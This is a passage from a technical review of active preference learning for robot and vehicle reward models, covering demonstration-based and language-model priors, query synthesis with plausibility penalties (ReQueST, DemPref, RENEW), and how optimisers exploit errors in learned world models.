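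The gain isn't due to failures alone, because the adapted models also saw successful examples of the same tasks. Still, other researchers have identified the same gap. *RoboReward* (2026) describes how to create failures from recordings that are mostly successes, by cutting a video short or pairing it with the wrong instruction. But a shortened video shows an unfinished task, not an object slipping from the gripper. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that robots usually lose progress through failed attempts and drops, while reward models learn mostly from successes and artificial failures.

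The air-taxi model has less need for failures because its fixed reward already makes every candidate land. This protection depends on the designers being right that the aircraft should always land. The table compares what happens under each method when such a belief is wrong.

| Method | Mistaken belief | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed landing reward | Landing is always better than waiting | The aircraft lands even in dangerous gusts, and comparisons between landings can't reveal the mistake |
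| Sign constraint | Experts always want less speed near the ground | The weight on speed moves towards zero, and the other weights may shift to explain the answers |
| Hard constraint | Every landing must take less than 60 seconds | Better but slower landings disappear from the queries, and from the final behaviour if the limit still applies |
| Goal filter | Only completed landings are worth showing | The program gets no direct evidence about when a pilot should abandon a landing |

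A wrong sign is the easiest of these mistakes to notice, because the posterior concentrates near zero as answers arrive. With the others, the answers can still look consistent. To catch them, designers could use a few queries to test the assumptions, such as by asking the expert to choose between landing and waiting in a strong gust. If the program can't change the fixed terms, it should leave those answers out of the ordinary update, or it will adjust the wrong weights.

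## Starting from demonstrations and informed priors

The expert's answers cannot change a landing reward that the designers have fixed. Knowledge in the prior over reward weights is easier to correct, because later answers can outweigh it. Many programs still start with a uniform prior. Tung and colleagues note that domain knowledge could supply a better one, but use a uniform prior in all their experiments. An obvious source of a better prior is a demonstration, in which the person steers the robot or vehicle through the task before answering any questions.

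### From a demonstration to a prior

To learn from a demonstration, the program needs a model of how people demonstrate. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w · Φ(ξ′))

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have produced. The rationality coefficient β describes how skilled the person is. If β is zero, the demonstration is random and gives no information about w. If β is very large, the person almost always produces the best trajectory.

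Suppose a pilot can fly only the two landings from the first section, one smooth but fast and the other jerky but slower. If β is 1, a pilot who cares mostly about a smooth ride chooses the smooth landing with probability 0.80, and one who cares mostly about a slow touchdown chooses it with probability 0.40. After seeing the smooth landing, the program raises the probability of the smooth-ride weights from 0.50 to 0.67.

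A real robot can follow far too many trajectories to add up. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe a method called DemPref that leaves out the denominator. Starting from a uniform distribution over weight vectors of length at most one, they use the prior

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β w · ΣΦ(ξ))

where the sum now covers only the demonstrated trajectories. This is easy to compute, but it ignores what else the person could have done. Suppose a pilot flies a landing with feature values (−4, −5) when the only alternative was (−1, −7). The pilot has given up three units of smoothness for a slower touchdown, and the full model gives the slow-touchdown weights a probability of 0.86. The shortened formula gives them 0.35, because the landing still has a larger penalty for speed than for jerk. Subtracting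 the average of the two landings from the features first would raise this to 0.82, so the formula is safer when designers measure features relative to typical behaviour.

### How the prior changes the queries

A program with an informed prior can still choose queries by maximising information gain, averaged over weight vectors drawn from the new prior. Every user would give the same answer to the driving query about moving forward or backward. That answer can yield up to one bit if half of the probability lies on weights that favour reversing, but at most 0.14 bits if a demonstration of ordinary driving cuts that share to 2 per cent. The program will then probably find a better question. Some absurd queries therefore disappear even though the acquisition function does not measure realism.

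Starting from a demonstration may make the remaining queries more extreme. As the range of candidate weights narrows, two trajectories have to differ more for a comparison between them to be informative, as in the earlier landing example. A good demonstration narrows that range before the first question, so a program that searches freely for trajectories may start with exaggerated contrasts that it would otherwise reach only later.

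### Keeping the demonstration in the query

DemPref also has an optional procedure, which Palan and colleagues call iterated correction, that keeps one sensible trajectory in every query:

1. The person gives a demonstration, which the program uses for the prior and also stores.
2. The program searches for two new trajectories that would be most informative alongside the stored one.
3. The person ranks all three.
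4. The program updates the posterior, stores the trajectory ranked first, and returns to step 2.

Palan and colleagues introduced the procedure because their optimiser can stop at a local optimum where neither new trajectory reveals much about what the person wants. The stored trajectory is at least roughly competent, and only a trajectory that the person ranks higher can replace it. The two new trajectories may be as strange as before. A person shown one normal drive and two strange ones can easily rank the normal drive first, but still has to rank the other two.

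The program learns from the whole ranking through the Plackett–Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the three options and then the better of the remaining two. For the order a, b, c, the probability is

P(a, b, c | w) = exp(R(a)) / [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)) + exp(R(c))] × exp(R(b)) / [exp(R(b)) + exp(R(c))]

If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the person gives the correct order with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Three options have six possible orders, so a ranking can provide up to 2.6 bits, compared with at most 1.6 bits for naming only the best of three and one bit for comparing two.

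DemPref chooses its trajectories by volume removal. Retaining the stored trajectory as an option doesn't fix that method's flaw, because three copies of that trajectory would still get the highest possible score.

### Separate tests of the prior, the ranking and the retained option

Palan and colleagues tested each part of DemPref with simulated users. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true weights, and ran each condition eight times. The table shows how many queries DemPref needed without each part to reach the accuracy it had after ten queries with that part.

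| Part of DemPref | Task | Queries needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior from one demonstration | Driving | 30 |
| Prior from one demonstration | Lunar landing | 35 |
| Prior from one demonstration | Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |
| Retained option, poor demonstration | Driving | Far more than 25 |
| Retained option, poor demonstration | Lunar landing | About 20 |
| Retained option, good demonstration | Driving | About 20 |
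| Retained option, good demonstration | Lunar landing | About 15 |

The last result was not statistically significant. In a separate test, ranking three options taught the program as much as picking the best of five.

The prior alone therefore saved 10 to 25 queries. Adding demonstrations didn't always help. Three demonstrations did better than one in lunar landing and early in the driving task, but worse in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Each extra demonstration adds to the exponent in the formula for the prior, so the prior becomes more concentrated even if the demonstrations are poor.

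The retained option helped most when the demonstration was poor. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal searches for varied trajectories. If the stored trajectory is already good, better ones tend to resemble it, so the search is unlikely to produce them. Part of the benefit may come from having users rank three trajectories instead of comparing two. Experiments with simulated users also can't show whether a sensible option helps people judge strange ones.

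### Fifteen people and a robot arm

The study with people left out the retained option. Fifteen participants taught a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each used one system that learned from five demonstrations alone and another that used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 queries. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers because the two systems had reached similar accuracy with them in simulation.

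Participants then watched the robot carry out what it had learned in a slightly different scene. They thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future training (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The system that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. When the block stood closer to the robot in the new scene, the arm sometimes didn't reach for the goal.

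The study supports adding queries to demonstrations. It doesn't show how much the demonstration improved the queries, because no participant used queries alone. Participants did not rate DemPref easier to use (p = 0.30). Several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each query, and one found the queries hard to understand.

### Whether demonstrations should come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) argues that requesting a demonstration before asking questions is always at least as good as requesting it afterwards. The total information is the sum of what the demonstration provides and what the answers add to it. The demonstration provides the same amount at either time because the program doesn't choose it, but a program that has already seen it can choose better questions.

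They present this as a theorem for programs that maximise information gain. The argument is sound for a single query. Over a series of queries, a program that always picks the best next query may not produce the best series, so in principle the reverse order could sometimes work better.

In simulations on four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that having a demonstration mattered far more than when it came. They combined one demonstration with 15 queries and repeated the experiment with 100 random rewards. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only by a small margin. Leaving it out was much worse, especially during the first few queries.

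Each of these demonstrations was the highest-reward trajectory available, so the researchers set β to 0.2, ten times their usual value. If a demonstrated trajectory has a reward 50 units higher under one weight vector than under another, the demonstration multiplies the odds of the first vector relative to the second by 2.7 at the usual β and by about 22,000 at the higher one. A person's demonstration seldom deserves that much trust. Palan and colleagues cite a study which found that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do themselves, so a driver with this preference would consistently give misleading demonstrations.

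When a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations, later training on comparisons can overwrite what it learned. Cao and colleagues first trained a network on demonstrations of a robot pressing a button and then continued training it on comparisons. The robot's success rate stalled at 20 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when they used a separately learned correction, as in the previous section. The Bayesian methods avoid this problem because the prior remains a separate factor in the posterior, so later updates don't overwrite it.

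### Features that the teacher neglected

Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person at the table. The demonstrations then give little evidence about how far the mug should stay from the person. A program built on the assumption that the teacher paid equal attention to every feature will still infer a weight for that distance from whatever distances happened to occur.

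An error of this kind can go undetected because it lowers the expected information gain from queries that could correct it. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of −0.3 on distance to the person, with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the true weight is 0.4. A query whose two trajectories differ only on this feature, by four units, then has an expected information gain of about 0.02 bits. With a broad prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same query would have an expected gain of about a third of a bit. The program with the misleading prior therefore has little reason to ask this query. Even if it did, it would need about 23 answers to such queries just to bring its most probable weight up to zero.

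Merker and colleagues therefore edit the demonstration-based prior before asking any questions. They approximate it with a normal distribution and sort the features into three groups. Their earlier method uses the variance of features in the demonstrations to detect those the teacher neglected. To identify irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, they ask the language model GPT-5.2 about each feature ten times and take the majority answer.

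| Feature | Centre of the edited prior | Width of the edited prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As in the demonstrations | As in the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Zero | Flat |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Narrow, and narrower if the language model's votes agree |

Because the program is mostly uncertain about the neglected features, it gains little from contrasting distances to the apple. But nothing stops it from choosing movements that swing the mug over the apple. Whether the movements look sensible still depends on which ones are in the candidate set.

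In simulation, Merker and colleagues gave the program ten demonstrations and varied which one or two features the teacher had neglected. Compared with standard active learning, which uses the demonstrations as they are, the edited prior raised the reward of the program's chosen movements by an average of 13.0 per cent after five queries and 11.3 per cent after ten, across 20 combinations. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four queries in a task where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the teacher had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

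Much of the gain came from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about neglected features. A variant of the program that only suppressed irrelevant features did better than standard active learning but worse than the full edit. Another, which only replaced the original prior with a normal distribution, did worse than standard active learning.

If the program misclassifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it resets a useful weight to zero. In the coffee task, this sometimes happened with the height above the table, and the program started behind a version that knew the correct groups and stayed behind until the answers had replaced the lost information. The opposite mistake may last longer, because if the program classifies a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading weight and, as in the example above, rarely asks about it. The same could happen to an important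 feature that the language model labels irrelevant.

### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

Merker and colleagues tested their method with 12 people in the coffee task. They varied whether the program used the edited prior and whether participants were told which feature the program was uncertain about and asked to focus on it. Each participant tried all four combinations and answered ten queries on each of two tasks. The researchers showed the movements in simulation without filtering out unacceptable ones, partly because they expect a reward learned only from acceptable behaviour to give unacceptable behaviour too high a score.

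The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount. Using both improved it by more than their separate effects combined. Only the explanation made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It also lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, while the prior had no effect on workload.

Some participants disliked concentrating on a single feature, and one was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others. Overall, participants showed no significant preference among the four versions. In earlier simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped in the first few queries, but the learned reward then got worse. The program's instructions were to ignore the other features, so people's answers could not show how to balance the neglected feature against them.

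The study tests the method under favourable conditions. The researchers gave the program the correct groups, so no participant had to overcome a sorting error. They also told participants what the robot should achieve and used simulated demonstrations.

A test with a physical robot carrying a knife through a kitchen showed how much the candidate set matters. When the demonstrations had neglected a cat on the counter, standard active learning moved the knife closer to the cat than the edited prior did. Both methods and random queries led to similar behaviour when the demonstrations had instead neglected the direction of the blade. The candidate set contained many pairs that differed in blade direction, so even poorly chosen queries could teach the program about it, but movements that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer.

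### Priors from language models

A language model can supply a prior when no one has given a demonstration. Asking it for reward weights directly is awkward because the weights have no natural units. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) asks for trade-offs instead, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 Swiss francs, a minute of travel should count half as much as a franc. The method uses such answers to set the centre of a prior, then updates the prior as the traveller makes choices.

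The tests used seven sets of survey or travel data covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the program had observed any of a person's choices, its accuracy in predicting them was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than with an uninformed prior. The advantage was often brief, and on three of the datasets it disappeared after a single observed choice.

Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a researcher would have to survey to obtain an equally good prior. The number was between about six and 40 when measured by a score that penalises confident mistakes. When measured by accuracy alone, it was about six at most on every dataset except the one on beer. Telling the language model about the individual added little on most datasets, so the prior mainly reflected general knowledge of the task. The study used choices already on record, so it did not test how such a prior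 would affect which queries are selected.

The language model's estimates of its own uncertainty were much worse. On the Swiss travel data, the researchers had to widen its ranges about 16-fold before the program learned as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad spread, which they used in their main experiments. An overconfident prior would be especially harmful to a program that chooses its own queries, because it would choose few queries about weights whose ranges are already narrow.

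*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) compares two ways of turning a person's written instructions into a prior over weights. In the first, a language model suggests several weight vectors, and vectors close to them get a higher probability. In the second, the model gives a range for each weight, and everything outside the range gets zero probability, which no answer to a query can change. The first worked better on both tasks, planning car routes and guiding a simulated household robot.

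The choice of language model also mattered. In the household task, after five pieces of feedback, the plan based on one model's weights fell about 0.6 units short of the best plan, compared with 1.4 for a method that used no language. With another model, the shortfall was 3.9 because it badly misinterpreted some instructions.

A language model can also write the reward itself. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write five reward functions for each simulated task, kept the one that performed best, and learned a correction to it from comparisons. In tasks with a robot arm, this gave higher success rates and faster learning than starting from a hand-written reward or one learned from demonstrations. In simulated walking, learning was slower than with the hand-written reward. They argue that any reasonable starting reward also makes the queries easier to judge, since the robot is already moving towards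 a goal when people first see it. Their main experiments could not test this because a program answered the queries.

### Queries from language models

Mahmud and colleagues also used a language model to screen queries. Their program ranks pairs of trajectories by an acquisition function, and the language model goes down the list until it finds a pair it predicts the person can answer. It bases this prediction on what the person has said about earlier questions.

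In the route-planning task, the simulated user could answer about 64 per cent of all available queries but only 43 per cent of the top-ranked ones. The acquisition function explains much of this gap. Mahmud and colleagues define the score as the average probability that a person with given weights will choose the worse option, so it is highest for ties. Information gain instead subtracts a similar quantity.

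Screening raised the share of answerable queries to 58 per cent. The language model accepted 72 per cent of the answerable queries, but also 38 per cent of the unanswerable ones. At these rates, if 43 per cent of all queries are answerable, 59 per cent of the accepted ones should be, which is close to the observed figure. A screen helps only if it accepts answerable queries at a higher rate than unanswerable ones, and the smallest model tested did not do this on either task. The simulated user gave no answer when the two trajectories were too similar on the features that mattered most to it, so the experiment shows that a language model can detect some near-ties, but not that it can detect implausible behaviour.

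*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write trajectories as well as judge them. Early in training, a robot moves almost at random, so a choice between two of its movements reveals little about the task. PRIMT therefore starts with a varied set of trajectories that attempt the task, though it doesn't assume they are good. Like the stored demonstration in DemPref, they allow a comparison to include purposeful movement.

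Later, the language model searches for the smallest change that would make a trajectory that won a comparison lose. For example, if a robot arm grasps an object and lifts it, the altered version might close the gripper too early. The two trajectories differ at only a few steps, so the program can identify which steps explain the preference. Such small differences are nearly the opposite of the exaggerated contrasts that an unconstrained search for informative queries tends to produce.

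Wang and colleagues tested the whole system on eight simulated tasks and report that it outperformed other methods that learn from language models' judgements. Language and vision models supplied the preferences instead of people, so the results don't show whether a person would notice a small edit to a robot's motion or find the generated trajectories easier to compare.

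## Penalising improbable trajectories with a learned model

Designers can often record how a vehicle or robot moves even when they can't say what makes a movement plausible. They can fit a statistical model to these recordings and use it to score possible queries. Reddy and colleagues used this idea in ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), which generates trajectories from scratch and weights their plausibility by a parameter λ.

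The person sees one trajectory at a time and labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, rather than comparing trajectories. The program converts these labels into rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace the labels.

### How the program composes a query

1. An agent moves around the training environment, for example at random, while the program records it.
2. The program fits a model p(τ) to the recorded trajectories.
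3. For each of four acquisition functions J, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ).
4. The person labels the four trajectories. The program retrains its reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 3.

The person ends the session when the reward model's predictions look right. The agent then chooses its actions by simulating possible futures with the learned model and picking the one with the highest predicted reward.

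Up to a constant, the plausibility score of a trajectory is

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where s₀ is the starting state, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The score depends on how likely each state is to follow from the previous state and action. No term measures how likely the action was. A car that steers into a field pays no penalty if the model predicts that such steering leads into the field. "Probable" in this formula is a graded version of physical possibility, and has little to do with typical driving. The penalty would not necessarily remove the crash-or-reverse query, since both versions of the blue car obeyed the simulator's physics.

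When states are images, the program searches over short lists of numbers instead of adjusting pixels. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each image into such a list (eight numbers for handwritten digits, 32 for a racing game) and generates an image from any list of that length. Searching this way excludes most meaningless images, whatever the value of λ.

### Four acquisition functions

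The ideal query would improve the agent's later performance the most, but nobody can compute which query that is for a realistic task. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes, each of which produces its own trajectory. The last column describes the results in Car Racing, a video game seen from above. Every trajectory there follows the learned dynamics.

| The program maximises | Purpose | Resulting query |
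|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the labels | Get labels likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from earlier trajectories | Add variety | The car stays still |

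To measure uncertainty, the program trains four neural networks on the same labels from different random starting points and calculates how far each network's predictions are from the average of all four. This is the information gain of a label, averaged over the steps, with the four networks in place of sampled reward weights.

Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward catches the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. In a navigation task on a square map, the early labels were neutral in the lower left and good at the goal, which was further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated this trend and predicted high reward beyond the goal. The first reward-maximising queries were therefore in the upper-right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and later queries clustered inside the goal.

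Reddy and colleagues also removed one acquisition function at a time. In Car Racing, removing the search for low reward hurt performance most, because the program rarely encounters unsafe states unless it searches for them. In the digit task, searching for novelty helped at first but later wasted queries on images that looked much like earlier ones.

### What λ changes

When λ is zero, the program can choose the states as freely as the actions. An aircraft can be at 300 metres in one frame and at 100 in the next if that raises the value of the acquisition function.

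At intermediate values of λ, a trajectory can still break the dynamics if doing so raises J by more than the penalty. Suppose the model's prediction error for each state is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A jump of kσ from the prediction lowers log p by k²/2, so a jump that raises J by 2 increases the penalised objective as long as λk²/2 is below 2.

| λ | Largest jump worth making |
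|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 20σ |
| 0.1 | 6.3σ |
| 1 | 2σ |

Because the penalty is quadratic, small violations add little to it. Moving an aircraft 10σ from its predicted path adds a penalty of 50λ if it happens in a single step, but only 5λ if the deviation is spread evenly over ten steps. An optimiser will therefore tend to produce a slow drift, such as an aircraft gaining height without thrust, which a person may miss even if they would spot a sudden jump at once.

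In the "infinite" setting, the program optimises only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model predicts every later state. The resulting behaviour can still be wild, and it can be physically wrong wherever the model is wrong.

### The experiment with different values of λ

Reddy and colleagues compared values of λ on three tasks, using simulated users and three random seeds.

| Task | Training situations | Test situations | Best setting |
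|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | Intermediate |
| Reaching a goal on a map with a trap | Start in the lower left corner | Start in the upper right corner, near the trap | Zero |
| Car Racing | Ordinary starts | The same | Infinite |

The navigation result follows from the design of the task. Each query is one step from the starting corner, and a step covers at most a hundredth of the map's width. A query that obeys the dynamics can never reach the trap, so the program can't learn about it. Reddy and colleagues intended this as a sanity check and tested only the two extreme settings.

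In the digit task, the penalty depends on how far an image lies from the centre of the compressed space. The autoencoder was trained on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training situations, so images needed for the test also counted as probable. If Reddy and colleagues had fitted the autoencoder only to the digits 5 to 9, the same penalty would probably have steered queries away from the missing digits. The benefit of an intermediate λ in this task therefore depends on a model that already covers the new situations.

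Car Racing gives the clearest support for realistic queries, meaning trajectories that follow the learned dynamics. Reddy and colleagues found that the original search produced incomprehensible trajectories here even when λ was high, so they changed it to start from a real frame and build each later state by blending five predictions from the dynamics model. This restriction probably made even the λ = 0 queries more orderly than those from an unrestricted search.

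Reddy and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to give up some information for plausibility if the test situations resemble the training ones, and some plausibility for information if they differ. Consistent with this, they also found that synthetic queries did no better than real trajectories, and sometimes did worse, when they tested the digit and navigation models in the training situations.

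But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because synthetic queries also beat real trajectories in Car Racing, which had no shift. They did better there because the real trajectories were repetitive and rarely left the road. Across the tasks, the program did well when its queries reached the states that the reward model would later have to score. In navigation, this required trajectories that violated the dynamics, while in Car Racing deliberately bad driving was enough.

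### Whether odd queries were hard to label

Reddy and colleagues also suggest that the infinite setting did best in Car Racing because users find unusual queries difficult to interpret. Their experiment can't test this, because none of the labels came from a person who could get confused or lose patience. In the two games, a formula computed the labels from the displayed state. In the digit task, a classifier gave each image the label of the known digits most similar to it.

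Another possible explanation for the result is unrelated to labelling. The agent plans by simulating futures with the dynamics model and scoring the simulated frames with the reward model. Queries in the infinite setting come from the same process, so every label trains the reward model on the kind of frame it will later score, whereas labels for garbled frames train it on images that the planner never produces.

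Labels might also have been wrong for some odd queries, because a formula or classifier returns an answer for any input. For example, the classifier would assign a definite digit to the kind of blur that people labelled inconsistently in Lang and Baum's experiment. A simulated user that answers this way would make odd queries look more useful than they are.

The only human evidence in the study is the researchers' own remark about incomprehensible trajectories. To test the explanation, they could have people label trajectories made with several values of λ and check how often two people agree. They could then train one reward model on those labels and another on correct labels for the same trajectories. Comparing the two models would isolate the effect of labelling errors.

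### People labelling imagined video

Two years later, in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI ran ReQueST with people. They trained an agent to collect three apples in a simulated arena, which it saw in first person. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. Their roughly 15,000 trajectories were used to train a dynamics model that predicts video frames. The program generated short clips with this model, and for each clip a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips used random actions. Another 200 used actions chosen to maximise or minimise predicted reward, with every frame following the learned dynamics, as in the infinite setting. Drawing all the curves took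 ten hours.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid it. ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, almost all of them contractors' slips during exploration. Retraining without the trajectories that contained slips made no significant difference to the agent's safety. The retrained agent had never seen a fall, but people had marked the approach to the edge as bad.

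Rahtz and colleagues showed that people can label imagined video well enough to train a useful agent. They used only trajectories that followed the learned dynamics, so their results don't show which λ suits human labellers. Even these clips were often hard to interpret, because apples flickered in and out of existence and, in long clips, the whole scene could become a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues report that these faults made the human feedback worse.

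These queries could show sensible behaviour in unrealistic images, whereas in queries showing a car that keeps crashing, the behaviour itself is unrealistic. A penalty on improbable actions would not have fixed the images, but a better video model might have.

The instructions for labelling broken clips may also have affected the reward. If a clip became too blurry to follow, contractors had to draw the curve at zero, the same value as for a view without apples, so the program could not distinguish the two cases. If an apple vanished as the agent approached and came back when the agent reversed, contractors had to treat it as a new apple. This could reward a plan that works only because of the model's mistake, such as repeatedly approaching the same imagined apple.

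### What the recordings make probable

Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to wander through the whole arena, not just collect apples, because a dynamics model is reliable only where it has data. In a driving task, recordings of random driving include little fast cornering. Recordings of experts include it but leave out most crashes, so a model trained on them has to extrapolate what happens after a collision.

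The recordings matter even more if the model also scores the choice of actions, as a model fitted to whole flights would. If the recorded aircraft chose at random among the 16 accelerations of the landing study, every sequence of 20 actions would be equally probable, so the action probabilities wouldn't distinguish a smooth landing from a dive into the ground. Expert recordings would make the dive extremely improbable, but they would do the same to any query that could show how much worse a dive is than a rough landing.

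With mixed recordings, the logarithm makes the penalty fairly mild. The penalty is about 4.6λ for a manoeuvre that makes up one recording in a hundred, and 13.8λ for one in a million. A query can easily be informative enough to outweigh this, so rare behaviour can still appear in queries if the model has represented it correctly.

Maximising probability can favour an average trajectory over typical ones. If recorded flights deviate from an average path by independent, normally distributed amounts at 100 points, the average path has a log-probability about 50 units higher than a typical flight, although no aircraft has ever flown it exactly. A high λ pulls both options in a comparison towards this path until they look alike. The digit task has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its penalty is lowest at the centre of an eight-dimensional space, but a typical image would lie about 2.8 units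 from the centre. Designers could avoid this problem by penalising a trajectory only if it is less probable than most of the recordings.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that can't act in the real environment, so it learns the dynamics from old recordings and asks about imagined trajectories. In a small artificial problem, it needed the fewest questions when the recordings showed nearly optimal behaviour. Recordings of poor behaviour required more questions because the model was less accurate in the situations a good policy would visit. Recordings of perfectly optimal behaviour were harder to learn from than nearly optimal ones because they lacked variety.

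### How a search exploits the model's errors

An optimiser is more likely than random sampling to find a model's mistakes. Suppose one imagined trajectory in a thousand contains an error that makes it look unusually informative. Ten random trajectories will include at least one such trajectory about 1 per cent of the time. A search through 100,000 trajectories will find about a hundred of them and probably return one.

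Errors also accumulate over time. If each predicted step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, a ten-step trajectory has a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 50-step trajectory has a 39 per cent chance. The queries in Car Racing and the clips in the apple task were both 50 steps long.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises the problem. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. The paper calls it exploitable if one policy is truly better than another but the model ranks them the other way round. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, for example if it contains a policy and every small variation of it. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly or rate them all the same. A small set of policies does not, in general, guarantee that the model is unexploitable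 either. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of unexploitability holds, which is an argument for short trajectories.

The theorem concerns only the existence of at least one wrongly ranked pair, not how often actual queries would be affected. A query that includes an impossible trajectory can also yield a correct answer. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which the model lets an agent pass through a wall. A person who compares this route with a legal one may prefer it because it reaches the goal sooner, and that answer is accurate evidence that the person values speed. The harm comes later, when an agent that plans with the same model tries to go through the wall.

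### Penalising uncertainty instead

A model can assign a high log p to an impossible trajectory. Pace and colleagues therefore train several dynamics models on different samples of the recordings and, instead of using log p, lower a trajectory's value where the models' predictions differ. This penalty catches unfamiliar situations even if each model assigns its own prediction a high probability, but it misses errors that all the models share.

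To compose a query, their program includes this penalty and finds the best policy under each of several plausible rewards. It then simulates the policies and shows the two trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain. Pace and colleagues compared this method with choosing the most uncertain pair from the recordings, and with a method that could act in the real environment. The table shows how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible performance on a 100-point scale.

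| Task | Recorded pairs | Imagined pairs | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Recorded trajectories are more realistic than imagined ones by any standard based on real data, but learning from them took more answers on every task. This is probably because few recorded trajectories show what a good policy would do, so many of the answers rank behaviour that the agent will never choose. Imagined trajectories also have a practical advantage in medicine, because an expert can judge them without access to real patients' records.

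The comparison changes both the source of the trajectories and the rule for choosing them, so it can't isolate the effect of plausibility. A separate test on the small artificial problem comes closer by removing the penalty on uncertain dynamics from the simulated queries. Performance fell because the program used questions on situations it could not predict. The penalty therefore helped there even without assuming that strange trajectories confuse people.

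### Reusing the planner's simulations

A program that plans with a dynamics model already simulates many trajectories, and some of them can serve as queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta et al., 2023) describes a planner that improves its action sequences in rounds. It simulates a batch, keeps the best sequences under the current reward, and samples the next batch around them. The program saves trajectories from every round and uses the pairs with the highest information gain as queries. The last round alone would produce options that are too similar, so the early rounds add less optimised alternatives that still follow the learned dynamics.

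On a simple maze, this method used many more trajectories in total than PEBBLE, which has no dynamics model. Liu and colleagues emphasise the large reduction in training runs, since their method needed 30 to succeed every time and PEBBLE needed 200. But the 30 runs don't include the 1,000 trajectories used to learn the dynamics, whereas PEBBLE used only 150 trajectories before training. In a version of the maze that the agent saw as images, the model-based method did use fewer runs in total. It used 2,800 and succeeded in 25 per cent of tests, while PEBBLE used 8,300 and never succeeded.

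A learned dynamics model is easier to justify if many people will use it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Each user after the first needs only a session of questions and some further training. In these experiments, however, a program answered the questions. It made no mistakes and skipped near-ties, so the results don't show how simulated trajectories look to a person.

### Asking which trajectory is realistic

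Designers can also use people's answers to correct the dynamics model, p. In *RENEW*, people judge which of two imagined trajectories is more physically plausible. Training adjusts p to predict their answers using the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in log-probability under p replacing the difference in reward. Katz and colleagues used similar judgements of landings to learn a reward, whereas *RENEW* uses them to change the dynamics model. In the maze example, a person who would choose the route through the wall for its speed would reject it when asked about realism.

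Each answer provides little information about a model with so many parameters. When learning small games from scratch, the program needed about a million answers to learn as much as it could from 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer answers. The program used 1,600 for each maze size, choosing starting points where several copies of the model made different predictions.

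| Maze | Correct predictions before repair | Questions from random starting points | Questions where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

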